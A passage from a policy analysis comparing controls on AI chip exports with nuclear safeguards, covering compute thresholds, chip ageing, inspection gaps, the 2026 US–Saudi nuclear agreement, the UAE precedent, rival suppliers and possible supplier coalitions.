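| 1 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 16,200 | 4 years |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 8,100 | 2 years |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 4,100 | 1 year |

The last column shows how the supplier's margin for error would shrink. If 1 per cent of a country's 100,000 H100s are missing today, whoever has them would need eight years to complete the run. Three years from now, the same chips could complete an equivalent run in one year. Chip accounting would gradually lose its advantage over nuclear accounting even if no more chips disappeared.

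An agreement can allow for some of this by setting dates for reviewing its thresholds and keeping reporting duties in force for as long as a chip works. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose that officials verify the disposal of chips that owners declare broken or obsolete, as they do with chemical and nuclear materials.

Gomes argues that rules for new chips can work even if old ones remain exempt, because the old ones will make up a shrinking share of total computing power. He compares this to the phase-out of leaded petrol. If the world's computing power doubled every year and all new chips had monitoring, the old chips would provide an eighth of the total after three years. But if training also became twice as efficient each year, those old chips could by then train eight times as many models of a given capability as they can now.

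Lowering the threshold would keep such models covered, but it would also cover more ordinary work. Ansari cites a warning that thresholds low enough to stop attacks with very small models would disrupt many academic and business uses. Changing the law also takes time. The EU's AI Act allows the threshold to change but has no formula for adjusting it automatically.

### There is no inspectorate for AI

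A nuclear supplier can rely on international inspectors instead of employing its own. It can also rely on the host state's declaration of all its peaceful nuclear material, whoever supplied it. But no treaty requires a country to declare its AI chips or training runs, and no international agency has the right to check them.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite this gap to argue against a treaty to halt AI development. Without verification, they say, each side would fear that the other was secretly continuing, so it would continue too. A bilateral promise to report training runs has a similar weakness, although a supplier can at least respond to a suspected violation by refusing to sell more chips.

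A supplier could do some of the inspecting itself. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend tamper-evident cameras, like those nuclear inspectors use, and more officers for site visits. They also say satellites can easily find undeclared data centres. That may be true of the very largest sites, but a site with 10,000 H100s can't be identified as an AI data centre from its electricity use alone.

Governments could also check each other. Ansari points to the Financial Action Task Force, whose members adopt common rules against money laundering and review each other's compliance without a formal treaty. Gomes would have regional authorities do the checking, under bodies such as the African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, so that importing countries wouldn't depend entirely on inspectors from richer ones. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that an AI system could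 examine the code at a data centre and report only whether the operator has complied, though both sides would first have to trust the system.

Time is a problem for all of these plans. Forty years passed between the founding of the IAEA and the model Additional Protocol. The hardware for the strongest forms of AI verification may take six to eight years or more. In Ansari's scenarios, the exporters' hold on chip manufacturing could weaken between about 2032 and 2036, so work that started now might finish just as suppliers were losing the power to insist on verification.

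The IAEA is less powerful than the comparison can make it sound. It works with the consent of the countries it inspects and cannot turn off a reactor. Nuclear suppliers also began exporting before the agency existed. Ansari therefore recommends building up from national rules and bilateral arrangements instead of waiting for a treaty.

Even if a bilateral arrangement worked well, American inspectors would have a right to inspect only American chips, not the Chinese or locally made ones in the next building. The host state could use its American chips as agreed and still carry out a large run on other hardware. Only a system in which the state declares all its chips could show that this wasn't happening.

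### How far does the comparison with uranium hold?

Hendrycks and colleagues claim less than their comparison with enriched uranium suggests. They want chips tracked and kept away from terrorists and small hostile states. To restrain rival great powers, they rely mainly on the threat that others would sabotage a dangerous AI project. They don't argue that export conditions alone would show one government what another was training.

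They are right that chips are "human-designed products, not inert raw substances". Engineers can design a chip to report its position and to stop working when someone takes it across a border, which a drum of uranium can't do. As long as the chip's security holds, this largely answers Ansari's objection that border detectors can't pick up chips as they can radioactive material.

Whether a chip's protections hold depends on who attacks them. Ansari expects companies trying to avoid the rules to attack mostly the software, while better-funded groups could also interfere with a chip's power supply or read out its secrets. Governments with specialised laboratories can alter individual circuits. Doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive, so he worries more about a government planting a hidden flaw during design or production. He concludes that tampering doesn't have to be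 impossible, as long as it leaves evidence.

That standard comes from the IAEA, and it depends on someone looking for the evidence. A host government that wanted to hide a training run would control the building, the chips and the inspectors' visas. Hendrycks and colleagues' proposals are much more convincing as safeguards against smugglers than against such a government.

Two of Ansari's objections, that inspectors need the host state's consent and that institutions take decades to build, also apply to nuclear safeguards. They are reasons to expect less from any such system. His objection about copying, however, identifies a real difference from nuclear material, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that a public release can't be undone.

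They also doubt that nuclear-style licensing would suit AI developers' safeguards, and prefer to make developers liable for harm, because good practice can change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. Officials who had to approve foreign training runs would face the same difficulty. The case for treating chips like uranium is therefore strong for locating them but weak when a supplier has to judge what they are computing.

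### Which differences can be repaired?

The table ranks the five differences from the easiest to repair to the hardest.

| Difference | Drafting can | Engineering can | Still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote use | Make a new user the trigger | Help to link the parts of a divided run | Hidden customers |
| Ageing | Review thresholds and keep duties in force until disposal | Put monitoring into new chips | Old chips that become more useful as methods improve |
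| Purpose | Require notice by size, whatever the purpose | Help to tell training from other work | Which training to prohibit |
| Inspectorate | Give the supplier access to its own chips | Reduce the number of visits and the secrets they expose | Declarations and checks that cover every supplier's chips |
| Copying | Require consent for authorised transfers | Slow down theft and restrict where a model runs | Recovery of a leaked model |

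Remote use is mainly a problem of how supply agreements are drafted. Dealing with the ageing of chips requires both better drafting and better hardware. Engineering can help most with identifying what chips are used for, but only governments can decide which uses to prohibit. Neither drafting nor engineering can get inspectors into host states that refuse to admit them, or retrieve model weights after they have spread.

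For a supplier that wants to see training runs, the lack of an inspectorate is a bigger problem than the copying of model weights, though copying is harder to fix. A supplier that learns of a run on its first day has weeks to act before there are finished weights to steal. Without inspectors or reliable hardware, it must rely on the operator's word that no run has begun.

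## Would host states and rival suppliers accept such rights?

A supplier can impose conditions only on buyers who prefer its goods with conditions to a rival's without them. For more than a decade, talks between the United States and Saudi Arabia kept stalling over US demands that Saudi Arabia give up enrichment and reprocessing and that it adopt an Additional Protocol. In July 2026 the two governments signed a Section 123 agreement that requires neither. The US energy secretary signed on 20 July and his Saudi counterpart on 22 July (Davenport 2026, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*).

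### The terms of the Saudi agreement

The agreement lasts 30 years and lets American companies supply reactors, equipment and low-enriched fuel. Saudi Arabia accepts the usual consent rights over reprocessing and retransfer. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group critical of the deal, Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium covered by the agreement only if both governments agree in writing after a two-year joint study. Enrichment would at first be limited to 5 per cent uranium-235. After a second study the governments could raise the limit to 20 per cent, a level that takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. The United States has never before transferred enrichment technology to a state without nuclear weapons.

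The published text doesn't settle who would build or run an enrichment plant. OGN, an energy trade publication, relays reports by CNN and the *Wall Street Journal* that American companies would build it and keep control of the sensitive technology. For the first ten years, Saudi Arabia reportedly could not develop enrichment on its own or buy it from another country. These terms may be in two side letters, which the US government has classified. If the reports are right, the United States got a ten-year pause, though it had once wanted Saudi Arabia to give up enrichment permanently.

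The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a bilateral safeguards agreement in place of the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA would carry it out. It applies to "covered sites", where the US–Saudi nuclear work takes place. Saudi Arabia would have to describe each building there, report what it imports from the United States, and give the IAEA a ten-year plan for its fuel cycle. Inspectors could enter with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they were already on the site, and take environmental samples.

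At those sites, the terms go further than ordinary comprehensive safeguards. But the Arms Control Association finds nothing in the agreement that lets inspectors enter undeclared sites, and uranium mines that Saudi Arabia runs alone would probably fall outside it. If a question remains after a visit, the two governments only have to consult the agency about how to resolve it. A chip supplier could easily end up in a similar position, with good access to the data centres that hold its own chips and none to the others.

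### Did the United States have to concede so much?

The official case for the Saudi nuclear deal is partly commercial. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promises American companies "great access" to the Saudi programme and calls the deal's non-proliferation standards high. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that Saudi Arabia could otherwise have turned to China or Russia. "We're not the only show in town," he said, according to KJLH's *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal*.

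Saudi Arabia had asked four companies, from Russia, China, France and South Korea, to bid for its first two reactors. Supporters of its nuclear cooperation agreement with the US say that critics judge the agreement by an unrealistic "gold standard", which requires a country to renounce enrichment and reprocessing and adopt an Additional Protocol. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks they have a point, since only two of the 26 US agreements, those with the United Arab Emirates and Taiwan, meet that standard. The head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, has called the Saudi agreement's inspection provisions satisfactory.

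The missing protocol is more unusual than the missing renunciation. FDD, a Washington research institute that wants Congress to oppose the accord, counts only two countries that have US agreements but no protocol, Argentina and Brazil (*Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards*, 2026). Those two had a joint nuclear accounting system when they concluded their agreements. Saudi Arabia has no such system, and its crown prince said in 2018 that the kingdom would follow "as soon as possible" if Iran developed a nuclear bomb.

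The argument about rival suppliers is also weaker for enrichment than for reactors. FDD found no public evidence that Russia or China had offered Saudi Arabia enrichment technology. As members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, both should withhold it from a country without an Additional Protocol or a suitable regional arrangement. Russia also has a commercial reason to hold back, according to the Arms Control Association. Its state company, Rosatom, prefers to sell reactors with a lifetime supply of fuel, so a customer that makes its own fuel is worth less to it.

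Competition therefore explains why the United States wanted a deal, but not why the deal had to include a path to enrichment. If the United States had refused to include one, it might still have lost the sale, along with the consent rights and the inspections at covered sites. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) had warned that denying technology works less well against a country that follows the safeguards rules and can turn to many other suppliers.

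### Where the review in Congress stands

The administration sent the U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement to Congress on 24 August 2026. In September, House Democrats introduced a resolution to block it, and on 15 October Senator Jeff Merkley's office announced a Senate version (*Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026).

In early December, before the Senate had voted on the Saudi nuclear agreement, WPXI's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote* reported that aides from both parties expected a close vote that the agreement would probably survive. The agreement will take effect after 14 December unless both chambers vote to stop it. Trump could veto their resolution, and the aides doubted Congress would override him.

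The dispute may continue after that date. The resolution's Senate sponsors plan to seek further restrictions once Democrats take control of Congress in January, according to The Straits Times' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*. Congress could, for example, pass a law that ties export licences to an Additional Protocol. Congress put conditions on licences under an earlier agreement with China.

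On 23 July Trump wrote that the deal was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several countries recognised Israel. The agreement itself contains no such condition. A government negotiating over chips would also face the risk that the supplier's president or legislature may ask for more after the signing, perhaps on a subject unrelated to AI.

### What the United Arab Emirates gave up in 2009

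In Article 7 of its 2009 agreement with the United States, the United Arab Emirates accepted a ban on enrichment and reprocessing on its territory, which Saudi Arabia later refused to do. At a hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2009), a speaker called the agreement the first by the United States to rule out nuclear exports until the partner's Additional Protocol was in force. World Nuclear News' *USA signs 123 Agreement with UAE* reported that the Emirates would buy fuel from international suppliers instead of making it, and that the United States could cancel the agreement if they broke the promise.

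In return, the Emirates could build a nuclear power industry quickly. A South Korean company, Kepco, built their four reactors at Barakah. According to The National's *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal* (2026), the Emirates still needed an agreement with Washington because the Korean design contains a lot of American technology and the US firm Westinghouse was a key contractor. The United States thus had leverage over a sale that a competitor had won. Its foreign direct product rule gives it similar leverage over chips made in Taiwanese factories.

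The Emirati promise has proved less secure than its wording suggests. The newspaper Dawn reported that in 2015, after the nuclear deal with Iran, a US congressman said he understood from the Emirati ambassador that the Emirates were considering dropping the promise. The agreement also lets the Emirates reopen its terms if another country in the region gets better ones, and the Saudi agreement may now give them grounds to do so.

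Saudi Arabia's position changed too. In 2008 it agreed in a preliminary arrangement not to pursue sensitive nuclear technologies (Arms Control Today, 2009), but by 2023 its energy minister wanted the entire fuel cycle. A chip supplier should therefore expect buyers to reopen old terms as their ambitions grow, and to compare their terms with their neighbours'. If it exempted one Gulf state from reporting its training runs, it would find it hard to make other Gulf states report theirs.

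### Why many countries call supplier controls discriminatory

Nuclear host states get reactors, fuel, training and a long-term relationship with an experienced industry. They may also get some assurance of future fuel supplies. The United States has long favoured a system in which a few countries enrich uranium and guarantee fuel to the rest, so that the rest have less reason to build their own enrichment plants.

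To a country outside the small group, this can look like a permanent dependency. Saudi Arabia would have to give up enriching uranium, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows under safeguards and which its suppliers continue to do. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has complained for decades that supplier controls restrict the peaceful trade the treaty promised them. The suppliers' 2008 exception for India strengthened this complaint, because it let India into the market without joining the treaty, while treaty members still faced extra conditions.

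Countries often accept intrusive checks when most others accept them too. The Arms Control Association reports that 144 states have ratified an Additional Protocol, and even the five recognised nuclear-weapon states apply versions of it to their civil programmes. Iran has long objected to restrictions that other states without nuclear weapons do not face. States may care as much about how many others a rule covers as about how strict it is.

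No treaty promises access to AI chips, so a chip importer couldn't appeal to a legal right, but it could still object that the terms were unfair. The AI Diffusion Rule's import limits on middle-tier countries were open to that objection. A duty to report training runs would also seem one-sided if American developers could carry out the same runs without telling anyone abroad.

The United States, as the supplier, could answer part of this objection by following the same rule. If it asked every host state to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, it could report American runs of that size in the same form, perhaps to an independent body. Nuclear cooperation agreements are mostly reciprocal already. But the United States probably has many more large runs than any partner, so it would disclose more than it received. US agencies raised this imbalance as an objection when GAO suggested facility-level nuclear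 reports.

### What a chip supplier could offer

Predictable access might be worth more to a host state than a lower price. The United States replaced its worldwide licensing system for chips less than two years after announcing it, so an operator could have planned a data centre under one set of rules and opened it under another.

In an agreement, the US government could promise licences for a stated number of chips over several years and list the only grounds for stopping them, such as an undeclared training run or a refusal to admit inspectors. This promise would resemble a fuel assurance but be weaker, because the government can license a sale but doesn't make the chips, and manufacturers may have other customers waiting. The agreement would also need to guard against new demands like the one Trump made of Saudi Arabia.

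If Malaysia, for example, agreed to regular chip inventories and notice of large computing runs, the United States could approve Malaysia's main operators once instead of requiring separate applications for most deliveries, as it does now. This would save time, and although the United States would lose the information it gets from individual licences, it would learn more about how the chips are used.

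The supplier could also allow larger volumes. A country that reported its training runs might get twice the roughly 50,000 H100s that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-tier country. But even 50,000 H100s are enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 58 days, so accurate reports matter more with each increase.

Dividing a large order into instalments would preserve some of the supplier's influence. Suppose a host state buys 100,000 H100s in eight quarterly deliveries of 12,500. After two deliveries it has 25,000 chips, which could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 116 days. If the supplier discovered an undeclared run then, it could withhold the other 75,000. After the eighth delivery, the supplier would have nothing left to withhold under that contract. Hussain's proposal for the Emirates relies on the same mechanism.

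### Who else sells the chips?

The United States is in a stronger position with chips than with reactors. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the world's advanced AI chips, whereas none of the four companies that Saudi Arabia invited to bid on reactors was American.

The main alternative to US chips is Chinese. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. Chinese output has probably grown since then.

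If a Huawei chip does four-fifths of the work of an H100, about 41,000 of them, roughly a fifth of the output that Kessler estimated, could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 90 days. China could therefore have equipped one friendly country for such a run, though its own developers would have had fewer chips. A rival with a small share of the world market can serve only a limited number of customers, but a particular host state may need only one alternative supplier.

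New rivals will struggle to enter the market because many steps further up the supply chain depend on one to three companies, by Belfield's count. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the leading accelerators, and two South Korean companies and an American one make nearly all the fast memory they use.

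A concentrated market gives leverage only to the countries where the suppliers are based. Wired-Gov's *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* describes nuclear supply chains as "notoriously oligopolistic" too, but Russia dominates several steps, so this concentration adds little to American leverage. The chip supply chain currently favours the United States and its allies, but in Ansari's scenarios their hold on it weakens in the 2030s, so a buyer who dislikes the terms might wait.

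### What happens after a cut-off

If a host state breaks the terms, the supplier's main sanction is to stop selling. Chips are easier to take back than reactors, but they still sit in a building the host state controls.

A power reactor typically needs fresh fuel every 12 to 24 months, so a cut-off will eventually shut it down unless the operator has a stockpile or another supplier, as India had in Russia for its Tarapur reactors. Chips don't need refuelling and would keep working after a cut-off. A host state with 100,000 chips would still have about 98,700 working after three years if they failed at 0.45 per cent a year, the replacement rate at one American computing centre.

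A host state cut off from new chips would lose its place near the frontier of AI. If frontier training runs keep doubling in size every six months, then a year after the cut-off its chips would take four times as long to complete one. Companies that rent out the newest chips would probably suffer even sooner, since their customers could move to a data centre in another country.

A government that wants a growing AI industry therefore has much more to fear from the sanction than one that wants a single powerful model. A 58-day training run would be over before the lack of new chips made any difference, and better training methods would keep making the old chips more useful. The threat of a cut-off can persuade a host state to sign and observe an agreement, but it can't stop a run that has already begun.

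Stopping sales also hurts the supplier, because its companies lose revenue and a rival may gain a customer. Host governments know this, and may doubt that the supplier would stop sales over a late report or one missing declaration. Smaller penalties, such as a delayed instalment or a return to case-by-case licences, would be more believable.

### Could the suppliers act together?

Suppliers can insist on more if they all ask for the same thing. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, for example, a host state would gain little by switching between members, because all would require the same safeguards. It would still gain by switching to a supplier outside the agreement.

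Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) puts more weight on what members owe each other. Its name recalls "Atoms for Peace", the 1950s US programme that offered civil nuclear technology to other countries. Members would regulate their own frontier AI developers, share the benefits of safe AI, and use their control of the chip supply chain to keep non-members from undercutting their rules. The first two commitments partly answer the charge of discrimination, because suppliers would also regulate their own companies and importers would have a claim to some of the benefits.

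Neither proposal addresses China well enough to solve the problem of a rival supplier. The draft *International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* makes China one of the leaders of its coalition. That would remove the main alternative source of chips, but the United States and China would first have to agree to limit their own AI training.

Among existing groups, Pax Silica is the closest in membership. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. Its members include Japan and South Korea, as well as the Emirates and Qatar, which import chips. Its declaration isn't binding and doesn't set common rules on what customers may compute, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group also began with a few governments and non-binding guidelines. Governments might also find it easier to write terms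 that host states can accept in a forum that already includes some of them.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 countries agree on lists of dual-use goods to control, has more experience with export rules. But it is unlikely to adopt new conditions on AI chips, because it decides by consensus and Russia is a member. Taiwan also doesn't belong to it.

### What the allies' laws allow

The governments that matter most can already restrict exports. The European Union's dual-use regulation lets member states control additional goods for public security, and the Netherlands has used it to require licences for some of ASML's less advanced machines since September 2023. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export controls in July 2023. South Korea and Taiwan license exports of strategic goods under their own trade laws, and in June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker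 SMIC to its list of companies that exporters need a licence to supply.

These powers were designed to control goods leaving the country. Officials can refuse a shipment, ask for a statement of end use, or make the buyer promise not to re-export. The four governments generally have no equivalent of the American foreign direct product rule. To require notice of a training run years after delivery, they would have to write that duty into the original licence or sales contract, or pass new laws.

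Their positions in the supply chain also differ. The Netherlands and Japan mostly sell machines and materials to chipmakers, so they can slow the growth of a rival chip industry but have few direct dealings with a data centre in the Gulf. South Korea supplies memory to the companies that assemble accelerators. Taiwan is closer to the final customer because its companies make many of the finished chips and servers. Most of those chips already fall under US rules, so Taiwan could share serial numbers and delivery records with the United States as a first joint step. This would require much less new law than a joint right to approve training runs.
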